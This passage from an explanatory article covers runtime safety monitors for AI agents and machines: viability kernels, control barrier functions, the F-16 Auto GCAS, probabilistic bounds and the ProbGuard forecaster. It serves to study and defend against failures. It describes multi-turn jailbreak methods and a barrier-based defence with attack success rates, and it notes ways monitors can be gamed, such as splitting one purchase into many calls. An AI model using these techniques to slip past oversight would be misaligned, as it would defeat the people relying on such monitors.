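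$$V(x) = \min\Big\{ \ell(x),\; \max_{a} \min_{d} V(f(x, a, d)) \Big\}.$$

The order matters here. The agent chooses first, and the environment responds with whatever is worst for that choice.

Suppose the rental company may add a surcharge of up to 1 unit in any hour when machines are running. Stopping from a rate of 5 takes four more paid hours, so it can cost 14 units instead of 10. At $(20, 5)$ the margin falls from 10 to 6, and the filter allows one hold instead of two, which is a modest loss for protection against surcharges.

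Planning for the worst case can also rule out every action. If the company could add the surcharge to an idle account as well, every budget would eventually run out in the worst case. The robust kernel would then be empty, and the filter would find no safe action. The designer would have to cap the total surcharge or require safety only over a fixed period. The usefulness of a worst-case guarantee therefore depends on what limits the designer can justify placing on the worst case.

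The calculation can also include a delay. If a person must approve the first cut and takes an hour, the fallback is to hold for one hour and then cut. This uses $r(r+1)/2$ units, or 15 when starting from a rate of 5, so the monitor must call the person while at least 15 units are left. Another option is to require a fixed reserve at all times, such as $V \ge 5$, which covers one lost hour at this rate.

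Even when the timing is right, the intervention is sudden. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026), a paper on robot hands, says a least restrictive filter "abruptly intervenes" when a violation is imminent. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car that intervenes only by braking at full force. Repeatedly switching between the agent and the fallback can also wear out machinery. To avoid these problems, some filters start slowing the agent's approach to a violation earlier, which gives it less freedom.

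### What a kernel costs to calculate

The budget agent's kernel fits in one formula because the agent has two state variables and one obviously best escape. Most systems have neither advantage. The usual method is to lay a grid over the possible states and run the deletion procedure on the grid points. Each added variable multiplies the number of points. With 100 values for each variable, two variables give 10,000 points, six give a trillion and ten give $10^{20}$. According to *A Modified Riccati Transformation for Decentralized Computation of the Viability Kernel* (2013), the computation these methods require grows exponentially with the dimension of the state. Even with simple variables the number of states is large, since fifty yes-or-no facts about an agent's files and permissions allow about $10^{15}$ combinations.

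A coarser grid takes less computation but is less reliable. In *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017), which applies the theory to managing natural resources, the standard algorithm approaches the kernel from outside. Its result generally includes some states that are already lost, though fewer as the grid becomes finer. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) describes the same problem and proposes a method whose errors are always on the safe side. This matters for a monitor that waits until the last moment, because an estimate that is slightly too large makes it intervene too late, while one that is slightly too small only makes it intervene a little early.

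The set of recoverable states, or kernel, may also need to be recalculated when conditions change. A racing car's recoverable states depend on the shape of the track, so a kernel for one track is wrong for another. A new tool or a changed permission could similarly make a software agent's kernel wrong.

Researchers have two main ways to avoid this heavy computation. One is to train a neural network to approximate $V$ from many simulated runs. CrossSafe describes this method, and ReGuard, a filter for language-model agents, uses it. The network can handle far more variables than a grid, but its estimates lack the proof that made the kernel attractive.

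The other approach is to choose one fallback in advance instead of trying to find every recoverable state. Before each action, the monitor simulates what would happen if the fallback began right after it. If the simulated run stays in $K$ and ends in a state where the system can safely remain, the monitor allows the action. For the budget agent, the monitor adds up the next few cuts and compares the total with the balance, without storing a kernel.

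A state that passes this test is recoverable if the model is right. Some states fail it even though a different escape would have worked, so the monitor may act earlier than necessary. Hobbs and colleagues add that a longer simulation is more sensitive to noise, which favours fallbacks that reach safety quickly.

### Pulling up at the last moment

Since 2014, fighter pilots have flown with a monitor of this second type, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which Lockheed Martin, the US Air Force and NASA developed for the F-16. It prevents crashes in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot is disoriented, distracted or unconscious. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 26% of the Air Force's aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

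The system has a single recovery manoeuvre, which is to roll until the wings are level and then pull up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity). The computer repeatedly predicts the path this manoeuvre would take and compares it with a stored map of the terrain, plus a safety buffer. It takes control when the predicted path would touch the buffered terrain, and returns control once the aircraft will clear the ground. A steep dive at high altitude therefore does not trigger it, because there is still plenty of room to pull out.

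The developers required the system first to do no harm, second not to interfere with the pilot, and only third to prevent collisions. The first requirement rules out the manoeuvre during aerial refuelling, for example, and whenever a supporting subsystem has failed, because a faulty navigation unit could make the aircraft roll upside down and pull into the ground. The second rules it out during landing and lets the pilot switch the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that this ranking was critical to the system's acceptance.

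In 1995, researchers ran flight tests to quantify "do not interfere". Pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles, pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable, and rated their anxiety and the timing. For each pull-up, the researchers measured how many seconds remained before even the best recovery would have scraped the ground. They settled on a threshold of 1.5 seconds. An alert pilot would have acted before then, so the system would not be a nuisance if it took over with less time remaining.

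Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, note that earlier efforts had used height above the ground instead of time. Height is a poor guide because 1,000 feet is ample in level flight but too little in a fast dive. A monitor that tracks only the balance in the budget example has the same flaw, because 12 units are plenty at a rate of 2 but too few at a rate of 6.

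In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Cockpit warnings sounded and the instructor radioed three times for the student to recover, but neither could help because the student was unconscious. Auto GCAS then rolled the aircraft level and pulled up, recovering it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

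By 2022 the system had saved 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to The Aviationist's *Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System Certified on USMC F/A-18s* (2025). Lockheed Martin counts 13 pilots saved in those F-16s. Cases like the one in Arizona are strong evidence because nobody else could fly the aircraft. They show that a monitor can wait until very late when its builders know how the vehicle moves, have a map of the danger and have tested the escape. They are weaker evidence about an agent that looks for gaps in the monitor, since the pilots did not want to crash.

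The US Marine Corps has adopted the same approach for its older F/A-18 Hornets. Its version first warns the pilot and takes over only if the pilot hasn't responded and has no time left to do so. These aircraft have manual throttles, so the computer can use the flight controls but can't change the engine power. NAVAIR's *Test squadrons prove ATAWS ready for legacy Hornet pilots* (2025) reports that test crews used 16 of 64 flights to check that the system would not warn or intervene unnecessarily. According to the trade magazine Aviation Week, the US Navy also plans to fit its newer Super Hornets and Growlers with Auto GCAS.

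Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted Auto GCAS mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also saw a danger that pilots who expect the system to save them might fly more aggressively and treat it as a combat tool, although its designers assumed that pilots would fly as they had before. The system was meant to prevent 98% of such crashes, so a pilot who relied on it often enough would eventually meet a case it could not handle.

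## The case for slowing the approach before the limit

A filter that waits for the last recoverable point lets the agent use its whole margin and then takes over abruptly. The third rule intervenes more gradually by letting the agent use only a limited part of its remaining margin at each step, so the agent can act freely far from the limit but has less room close to it. Several small corrections may disturb the agent's task less than one emergency stop. A margin that shrinks slowly also leaves time to discover that the monitor has made a mistake.

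### Control barrier functions

Engineers usually implement this rule with a control barrier function. Nagumo's theorem restricts a system only on the boundary of a safe set, where $h(x) = 0$. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, explain how to extend the restriction to the whole set. The safe set consists of the states with $h(x) \ge 0$, and in every state the controller must have at least one choice $u$ for which

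$$\frac{dh}{dt}(x, u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

Here $\alpha$ is a strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$, such as a constant times $h$. On the boundary, the right-hand side is zero, which gives Nagumo's condition again. Inside the set, $h$ may fall, but the maximum permitted rate decreases as $h$ approaches zero.

Some earlier versions required that $h$ never fall. Ames and colleagues consider that stricter than necessary, because it would prevent a system with a margin of 50 from dropping to 49, which is also safe.

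The car heading for a wall shows how the restriction tightens. Its margin was $h = 2s - v^2$, where $s$ is the distance to the wall and $v$ the speed, and $h$ changes at the rate $-2v(1+u)$. If $\alpha(h) = h/2$, the condition becomes

$$u \le \frac{h}{4v} - 1.$$

For a car moving at 4 metres per second, this gives the following limits:

| Distance to the wall (m) | Margin, $h$ | Highest permitted acceleration, $u$ |
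|---|---|---|
| 24 | 32 | 1 (full acceleration) |
| 20 | 24 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 16 | 0 (steady speed) |
| 12 | 8 | −0.5 (half braking) |
| 8 | 0 | −1 (full braking) |

A least restrictive filter would allow full acceleration at every distance in the table except the last, where it would demand full braking.

The proof that the car never hits the wall is short. Take $\alpha(h) = \lambda h$ with $\lambda > 0$. The condition then says that $dh/dt + \lambda h \ge 0$, so

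$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(e^{\lambda t} h\right) = e^{\lambda t}\left(\frac{dh}{dt} + \lambda h\right) \ge 0.$$

The quantity $e^{\lambda t}h$ therefore never falls below its starting value, so $h(t) \ge e^{-\lambda t}h(0)$. If $h$ starts at or above zero, it remains at or above zero.

Ames and colleagues point out that the condition also steers the system back if noise or a modelling error pushes it just outside the safe set. There $h$ is negative, and the condition forces $h$ to rise. This works only if some action can raise $h$. An agent that has overspent its budget has no such action, because no money comes in.

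### The same rule in steps

An AI agent acts in steps, so it needs a version of the rule for discrete time. Agrawal and Sreenath, in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems* (2017), developed one and applied it to a walking robot. In its usual form, the condition is

$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1 - \gamma)\, h(x_k), \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1,$$

so one step may use up at most the fraction $\gamma$ of the current margin. Applying the inequality $k$ times gives

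$$h(x_k) \ge (1-\gamma)^k\, h(x_0).$$

If the run starts in the safe set, neither factor on the right is negative, so the run never leaves the set. The argument assumes that the agent can always find an action that meets the condition. A function $h$ is a control barrier function only if such an action exists in every state of the safe set.

For the budget agent, the margin from the previous section works:

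$$h = b - \frac{r(r-1)}{2}.$$

Cutting spending leaves this margin unchanged, so a permitted action always exists. At $(60, 5)$, with 60 units left and spending of 5 an hour, $h$ is 50. Raising spending would lower $h$ to 39, and holding it steady would lower $h$ to 45. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the next value must be at least 40, so the filter blocks the raise and allows the hold. With $\gamma = 1$, the filter allows both because the next value only has to be zero or more. Because this $h$ equals the safety value function $V$, setting $\gamma = 1$ gives the least restrictive filter.

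Suppose the agent asks for a raise every hour, and the filter substitutes the closest permitted action:

| Hour | $r$ with $\gamma = 1$ | $h$ with $\gamma = 1$ | $r$ with $\gamma = 0.2$ | $h$ with $\gamma = 0.2$ | Lowest $h$ possible with $\gamma = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 5 | 50 | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 6 | 39 | 5 | 45 | 40 |
| 2 | 7 | 26 | 5 | 40 | 32 |
| 3 | 8 | 11 | 5 | 35 | 25.6 |
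| 4 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 30 | 20.5 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 20 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 13 | 5.4 |
| 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.6 |

Both agents stay solvent. The first spends all 60 units in 12 hours. The second spends 56 units over 19 hours, so it gets almost as much computing time, but later.

In exchange, no single missed check would overdraw the second agent's account, even if the agent raised its spending in that hour. The first agent has a margin of 3 after hour 4 and spends 8 an hour. If the monitor misses the next check and the agent merely holds its spending, the account will be overdrawn by 5 units before the monitor can cut spending. The second agent's tolerance for a missed check is the best argument for the third rule, since the least restrictive filter failed in just this way when the monitor was an hour late.

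But $\gamma$ limits only how fast the agent approaches the limit, not how close it eventually gets. From a margin of 50, the guaranteed minimum after $k$ steps is $50 \times 0.8^k$, which is about 5.4 after ten steps and 0.6 after twenty. The second agent stops at 4 only because it spends whole units, and one unit is more than a fifth of what remains. An operator who wants a permanent reserve of 5 units has to use $h - 5$ as the barrier instead of $h$.

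The limit also applies per step, however a step is defined. If the monitor checked every six minutes and kept $\gamma = 0.2$, the agent could use 89% of its margin in an hour instead of 20%. Tool calls have no fixed length, so an agent that splits one purchase into ten calls gets ten allowances. A designer can prevent this by setting the allowance per fixed period instead of per call.

### Choosing the closest permitted action

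If the agent's own action $u_{\text{agent}}$ meets the condition, the filter passes it unchanged. Otherwise it looks for the smallest correction that does:

$$u^* = \arg\min_{u} \; \lVert u - u_{\text{agent}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt}(x, u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

For many machines the condition is linear in $u$, which makes this a quadratic program, a standard problem that computers solve quickly. Ames and Xu (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, combine the safety condition with the machine's performance goals in one program. In adaptive cruise control, for example, the program may compromise on the driver's chosen speed but not on the distance to the car in front. Ames and colleagues use $h = D - \tau v$, where $D$ is that distance, $v$ the speed of the following car and $\tau$ the minimum time gap. With a gap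 of 2 seconds, a car travelling at 20 metres per second must stay at least 40 metres behind.

Agrawal and Sreenath found that in discrete time the program is generally nonlinear and therefore harder to solve. The budget agent avoids this difficulty because it has only three actions, so the filter can test each one.

Most software agents pose a different problem, because finding the "closest" action requires a way to measure the distance between actions. A hold clearly lies between a raise and a cut, but a command that deletes a folder has no obvious close alternative, so the filter can only refuse it or ask a person. Gradual restriction therefore suits quantities that the monitor can turn down, such as spending, speed, or the number of messages sent or records changed.

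The filter also fails if no action meets the condition. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, warn that this can happen when the safety condition requires more than a machine's motors or brakes can deliver. A careless choice of $h$ creates the same problem for the budget agent. Suppose the designer uses the balance itself, $h = b$, with $\gamma = 0.2$. At $(15, 5)$ the next balance must be at least 12, but even if the agent cuts its spending, the balance falls to 11. The filter then rejects every action, although the agent could still save the account by cutting its spending every hour.

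Ames and colleagues describe a way to construct a valid $h$ from a fallback manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving. The designer picks the manoeuvre and a quantity that must not become negative. The value of $h$ at a state is the lowest value the quantity would reach if the manoeuvre began there. Under mild conditions, this $h$ is a control barrier function. If the quantity is the balance and the manoeuvre is hourly cuts, $h$ is $b - r(r-1)/2$.

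If a valid barrier's safe set contains no forbidden state, the set lies inside the viability kernel. From any state with $h \ge 0$, some action leads to another state with $h \ge 0$, so the agent can avoid forbidden states indefinitely, which is all that membership in the kernel requires.

The converse can fail. With the slower fallback, in which a person takes an hour to approve the first cut, the barrier is $b - r(r+1)/2$. It excludes $(12, 5)$, even though immediate cuts from that state would have left 2 units.

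### When chance moves the state

So far the monitor has known exactly where each action leads. Suppose instead that random disturbances also change the state. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, observe that if the disturbances have no upper limit, the system will eventually leave any bounded safe set. Some disturbance will be large enough to push it out in a single step. A designer can then only limit the chance of leaving within a fixed number of steps.

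The usual bound goes back to work Harold Kushner published in 1966 and 1967. According to *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025), Kushner bounded the probability that a non-negative function of the state ever exceeds a threshold. In *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2007), Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas called such functions barrier certificates and used them to bound the probability that a system reaches its unsafe set.

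Let $B(x)$ be a risk function that is never negative and is at least 1 everywhere in the unsafe set $F$. Suppose that, whatever has happened so far, its expected value rises by at most $c$ in one step:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[B(x_{k+1}) \mid x_0, \dots, x_k\right] \le B(x_k) + c.$$

Then, for a run of $N$ steps,

$$\Pr(\text{the run enters } F) \le B(x_0) + cN.$$

To prove this, let $W_k = B(x_k) + c(N-k)$. This quantity is never negative, and its expected value never rises, because the second term falls by $c$ at each step. By Ville's inequality, the chance that such a quantity ever reaches 1 is at most its starting value, here $B(x_0) + cN$. Since $B$ is at least 1 in $F$, a run that enters $F$ must bring $W_k$ to 1 or more.

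If $B$ starts at 0.01 and rises by at most $c = 0.0005$ a step in expectation, the chance of leaving the safe set within 200 steps is at most $0.01 + 200 \times 0.0005 = 0.11$, or 11%. Over 2,000 steps the formula gives 1.01, which provides no information about whether the run will leave the safe set, since every probability is at most 1. If $c$ were zero, the bound would stay at 1% however long the run lasted.

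The disturbances don't have to be independent, but the limit on the expected rise must hold in every state the run can visit before it enters $F$, not just on average over past runs. It must also hold for whatever the agent does, so if the agent might look for weaknesses in the monitor, the designer has to check every action the filter permits. Small errors also matter. If the true rise is 0.001 a step instead of 0.0005, the bound over 200 steps goes from 11% to 21%.

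Cosner and colleagues consider this linear bound too weak for barrier filters and derive one that fits them better. Suppose $h$ can never exceed $M$ and the discrete barrier condition holds only on average, so that the expected next value of $h$ is at least $(1-\gamma)h$. A special case of their result is

$$\Pr(h \text{ becomes negative within } K \text{ steps}) \le 1 - \frac{h(x_0)}{M}(1-\gamma)^K.$$

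With $\gamma = 0.2$ and a full margin at the start, the bound after ten steps is 89%. Without randomness, the same $\gamma$ guarantees that the margin never runs out.

The bound is so high because a condition on the average margin lets an agent risk losing all of it. An action could have an 80% chance of leaving the margin untouched and a 20% chance of wiping it out. The expected margin would still be about 80% of what it was, but an agent that took this risk at every step would have roughly an 11% chance of lasting ten steps. To bring the bound down to 11% over 200 steps, $\gamma$ must be about 0.0006. A designer who faces random shocks therefore needs either a very small $\gamma$ or a condition that holds for the worst plausible shock, as in the robust kernel.

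Cosner and colleagues also identify a subtler error, which is to calculate the margin at the average state instead of averaging the margin across possible states. Suppose the budget agent has 54 units left and its spending rate is equally likely to be 4 or 6. The margin is then 48 or 39, for an average of 43.5, but the margin at the average rate of 5 is 44. A filter that uses the average state slightly overestimates the margin every time.

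### Barriers for text and dialogue

Researchers have also tried barrier functions on text produced by language models. The survey *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes an add-on filter that, as the model chooses each word, removes options that would take the text past a limit, such as a maximum toxicity score. The barrier function measures how far a classifier's score is from that limit.

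*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026) goes further and keeps the score a fixed distance below the limit, the same remedy as subtracting a reserve from $h$. If the text uses up part of the reserve, the filter restores it. The paper proves this for an idealised model that changes continuously and a smooth classifier, and makes no claim about deployed models.

A conversation is closer to an agent's run, because harm can build up over several turns. In a multi-turn jailbreak, a user gets a model to give a harmful answer by approaching it through harmless-looking questions. Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, built a barrier against this:

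1. They used four attack methods to generate 5,327 conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5, with 5 counting as unsafe.
2. An existing program turned every question and answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. They trained a small neural network to update a hidden state, also a list of numbers, after each question. This state stands for the conversation so far.
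4. A second network estimates, from the state and the next question, how likely each rating is. The safety score is the probability of an unsafe answer minus the probability of the most likely safe rating. A negative score means safe, the reverse of the usual sign.
5. The filter refuses a question if its score is above $-\eta$, where $\eta$ is a small reserve.

The training also penalises the second network if a question in the early part of a conversation is followed by one with an unsafe score. By default, this penalty leaves out the last three turns, on the assumption that the conversation may already be unrecoverable by then. This is a learned counterpart of the distinction between recoverable and lost states.

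The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, out of 200 harmful requests for each method, and the share of harmless XSTest prompts refused. Hu and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late 2025, when both were recent models.

| Model | ActorAttack, without → with filter | Crescendo | Opposite-day | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.0% → 3.5% | 56.5% → 26.0% | 72.5% → 32.5% | 0.4% → 2.6% |
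| GPT-5 | 35.5% → 4.0% | 35.0% → 15.0% | 32.5% → 10.5% | 5.2% → 12.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.0% → 11.0% | 37.0% → 30.0% | 25.0% → 13.5% | 3.5% → 7.4% |

The filter was trained on conversations with a much older model, so the improvement on newer ones is evidence that it carries over between models. It also worked against attack methods it was not trained on. When Hu and colleagues left ActorAttack and Opposite-day out of the training data, the filter cut ActorAttack's success rate against the small model Llama 3 8B from 42.5% to 17.5%, and Opposite-day's from 40.5% to 15.0%.

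Much of the protection came from the reserve. The GPT-4o results in the table use $\eta = 0.001$. With no reserve, Crescendo still succeeded 48.5% of the time against that model. But the reserve also lowered GPT-4o's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 87.0% to 62.7%. The filter refused 28% of the questions that the model would have answered correctly, and every refusal counted as a wrong answer.

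One of their example conversations shows that this score behaves little like a distance. The user wants instructions for a bank robbery and asks about heist films. With the sign reversed, so that positive means safe, the margin over the first five questions is 0.557, 0.623, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.217. The sixth question asks for a complete plan, which brings the margin to −0.0002, and the filter refuses. The margin falls by 99.8% between the second and third questions, although the third answer is safe.

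A rule that limited the decline to 20% a turn would have refused that third question. Hu and colleagues' filter instead refuses only when the score crosses a fixed line, so despite its name it is closer to the second rule, with a learned boundary and a small reserve. Gradual slowing needs a margin that falls gradually as danger grows, and a classifier's confidence doesn't necessarily fall that way.

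Hu and colleagues prove that a conversation stays safe if, at every turn, no reasonable question could produce an unsafe answer either immediately or on the following turn. However, the proof is about the learned networks. It would cover real conversations only if the first network correctly predicted how a conversation develops, the second matched the GPT-4o ratings, and those ratings were right. Someone would also have to check every reasonable question. Hu and colleagues instead assume that known attack methods supply the worst questions, and in use the filter checks only the question the user asks.

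The guarantee therefore doesn't hold once learning is involved. If its conditions had held in the tests, no attack would have succeeded, but between 3.5% and 32.5% of attacks on GPT-4o did. The method is still a useful classifier that takes the conversation's history into account. Other researchers already use it as a benchmark, and *TRACE* (2026), which presents a rival defence, describes it as the closest published alternative with released code.

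### Barriers as one layer of three

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, May 2026) gives barrier functions a narrower role. It argues that no single monitor can make an agent safe, because the necessary information becomes available at different times. Its example is a care-home robot that has to visit three residents, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone's rest.

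The first layer checks the plan against the user's wishes and the home's rules before the robot moves. For example, it rejects a visit during rest hours. The second checks whether the robot may operate under current conditions, and blocks entry to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The third uses barrier functions to control movement from moment to moment. One limits the force of the robot's arm as it hands over a glass. The design is called "assume-guarantee" because each layer guarantees what the next one assumes.

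The guarantees are probabilities. If the layers do their jobs with probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, the chance that all three succeed is at least

$$p_1 + p_2 + p_3 - 2,$$

even if their failures are related. With the paper's illustrative values of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, this gives 0.77. A more precise calculation multiplies the first layer's probability by the chance that each later layer succeeds once the earlier ones have. With values of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96 the result is 0.857. Bensalem and colleagues chose these numbers to illustrate the method and ran no experiments.

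Another of their formulas, which they present as a better lower bound, is actually an upper bound. It adds the chances that two layers fail together to the first bound. With their own figures it gives 0.830, while the exact formula gives 0.826, so an operator who relied on it would overstate the system's safety.

The division of labour doesn't depend on that formula. A ban on entering rooms during rest hours needs no margin, while a limit on the force of a robot's arm has an obvious one. Bensalem and colleagues also see an advantage in calculating the barrier from a separate model of the robot's movement. If one language model ran all three layers, a single misleading instruction could defeat them all, but a separately calculated limit on the arm's force would still hold if the language model misunderstood the request.

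## The case for acting on a forecast probability of harm

A language-model agent's next action varies from run to run, so nobody can calculate it the way an engineer can calculate how hard a robot's motors will make its arm press. Almost any action also has some small chance of ending badly.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) studies Markov decision processes (MDPs), models in which an agent chooses actions and chance helps decide what follows. To give a worst-case guarantee in such a model, a classical safety filter blocks every action that could later lead to harm, even if the probability is tiny, so it may block most of what the agent tries to do.

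The fourth rule accepts some risk, and the monitor intervenes only when the forecast chance of staying safe falls below a threshold, written $\theta$.

### How ProbGuard makes a forecast

ProbGuard, which Wang and Wei built with two colleagues, is the monitor from which the stove example comes. They released it in August 2025 and revised it for a software engineering conference in October 2026. It works in five steps:

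1. An expert defines the unsafe state and a few yes-or-no questions, called predicates, that bear on it. For the stove, they are whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for ten minutes. The answers reduce each detailed state of the house to a short symbolic one.
2. Before deployment, the agent performs each task 30 times, and ProbGuard counts how often each symbolic state follows each other one.
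3. ProbGuard turns the counts into probabilities. If state $i$ occurred $n_i$ times, state $j$ followed it $n_{ij}$ times, and $k_i$ different states could have followed it, the estimated probability of moving from $i$ to $j$ is

$$\hat{P}(j \mid i) = \frac{n_{ij} + 1}{n_i + k_i}.$$

4. These probabilities form a *Markov chain*, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. A program called PRISM calculates, for each state, the probability $P_{\text{safe}}$ that the agent will never enter the unsafe state.
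5. During a run, ProbGuard works out the current symbolic state and intervenes if $P_{\text{safe}} < \theta$. A higher $\theta$ therefore makes the monitor stricter.

The added 1 in the formula keeps ProbGuard from treating a transition as impossible just because it didn't occur in 30 runs. The expert can still rule out transitions that make no sense, such as a crashed car reaching its destination.

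A small version of the stove chain, with invented counts, can be solved by hand. Suppose the agent cooks dinner 30 times. It leaves the kitchen with the stove on eight times, always returns within ten minutes, and always finishes safely. From the kitchen, the chain can move to "dinner finished" (30 times) or "away" (8 times), which gives probabilities of 31/40 and 9/40. From "away", it can move back to the kitchen (8 times) or to "away too long" (never), which gives 9/10 and 1/10. If $p_K$ and $p_A$ are the chances of staying safe from the kitchen and from "away", then

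$$p_K = \tfrac{31}{40} + \tfrac{9}{40}\,p_A, \qquad p_A = \tfrac{9}{10}\,p_K.$$

The solution is $p_K \approx 0.97$ and $p_A \approx 0.87$. With $\theta = 0.9$, the monitor intervenes as soon as the agent leaves the kitchen. With $\theta = 0.7$, it does nothing until the agent has broken the rule, because no earlier state has a forecast below 0.87.

The estimated danger in this forecast comes entirely from the added 1, because none of the 30 runs ended badly. If just one of the eight absences had lasted too long, $p_A$ would be 0.75.

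The chain also gives the same forecast whether the agent left one minute ago or nine, so the monitor must warn as soon as the agent leaves or not at all. Splitting "away" into two states at five minutes solves this. If two of the eight absences lasted longer than that, the forecast is 0.98 in the kitchen, 0.91 during the first five minutes away and 0.73 after that. With $\theta = 0.9$, the monitor now lets the agent fetch the parcel and intervenes only if the agent is away for more than five minutes. But the 0.73 is estimated from only two absences, and every further split leaves less data for each state.

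### Results in driving and household tasks

Wang and Wei first tested ProbGuard on Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system, which doesn't use a language model. Many traffic laws set a deadline, such as requiring a car to start moving within ten seconds of a green light if nothing is in the way. The researchers therefore added a countdown to the state so that the chain tracks time, which the simple stove chain doesn't do.

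The table shows how many seconds before each violation ProbGuard gave its warning, and how often it raised an alarm on safe runs.

| Scenario | $\theta = 0.3$ | $\theta = 0.5$ | $\theta = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at a yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Stop at a red light, case 1 | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
| Stop at a red light, case 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| Stop at a red light, case 3 | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
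| Avoid a collision, case 1 | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| Avoid a collision, case 2 | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| Yield in a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| False alarms on safe runs | 0% | 75% | 100% |

At $\theta = 0.3$, ProbGuard warned of every violation without a false alarm, but three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation, too late for most manoeuvres. The longest advance warning, 38.66 seconds, came at a setting that also raised an alarm on every safe run, so an alarm at that setting could not distinguish unsafe runs from safe ones.

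Wang and Wei compared ProbGuard with REDriver, an earlier monitor that measures how far the car is from breaking a rule. REDriver gave no advance warning in three of the seven scenarios at its lowest setting, though the comparison doesn't include its false alarms. Wang and Wei argue that margins like REDriver's are hard to compare because one may be in metres and another in kilometres per hour, whereas a probability always lies between 0 and 1. Probability has the same advantage over the margins in the second and third rules.

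The household tests used an agent running on GPT-4o-mini. When the forecast fell below $\theta$, ProbGuard either halted the run or re-prompted the agent with a warning. As a benchmark, the last column uses the unmonitored results to calculate the share of tasks the agent would have completed if a monitor had halted runs at random, before any harm, until the unsafe share was equally low.

| Monitor | Unsafe | Completed | Completed with random halting |
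|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% | – |
| Halt, $\theta = 0.3$ | 29.17% | 48.96% | 42.6% |
| Halt, $\theta = 0.5$ | 21.35% | 41.14% | 31.2% |
| Halt, $\theta = 0.7$ | 5.20% | 20.31% | 7.6% |
| Halt, $\theta = 0.9$ | 2.60% | 10.42% | 3.8% |
| Re-prompt, $\theta = 0.9$ | 14.07% | 47.74% | 20.6% |

ProbGuard beat random halting at every threshold, so its forecasts carry information. But at $\theta = 0.9$, halting prevented 38 unsafe runs in every 100 and left 49 fewer tasks completed. Re-prompting at the same threshold prevented 27 unsafe runs and left only 12 fewer tasks completed, so the choice of intervention mattered as much as the forecast.

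Re-prompting also left 14% of runs unsafe. Setting $\theta = 0.9$ does not limit that share to 10%, because the threshold applies to the forecast in each state and an agent can ignore a warning.

### How many runs a forecast needs

Wang and Wei also calculated how many runs they would need to formally guarantee, with 95% confidence, that a forecast is within 10 percentage points of the true probability. For the probability that ProbGuard checks during a run, they would need 185 to 1,016. A stronger guarantee, covering every safety property written in the same logic, would require 530 to 100,000 runs in the household tasks. They chose to use 30 to see whether the monitor was useful with a realistic amount of data.

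The stronger guarantee can't be achieved in driving because the car stays in the same symbolic state more than 99.9% of the time, and rare transitions determine how the run ends. A 0.01% chance of a violation per step becomes a 63% chance over 10,000 steps, while a 0.02% chance becomes 86%. A small sample isn't enough to distinguish between these two per-step rates.

The tests are therefore evidence that ProbGuard's scores help separate dangerous runs from safe ones, but not that a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of safety. Even with 1,016 runs, a true probability of 0.81 could appear as 0.9. The guarantee also assumes that the symbolic states include everything that affects what happens next.

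Another approach is to calculate an upper limit on the risk instead of a single estimate. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) does this for policies that rely on fallible checks, such as a detector for personal data. The limit holds however the checks' errors are related. This matters because two detectors that each miss 5% of leaks will both miss 0.25% of leaks if their errors are independent, but 5% if they miss the same leaks.

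### Forecasts over a fixed number of steps

The stove chain has a safe ending, because dinner is eventually ready, but some chains have none. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) models office and programming agents with five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". The level depends on the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. The first two never go down, since an agent can't unread a file, and in the fitted chain every run eventually ends in a violation if it continues indefinitely.

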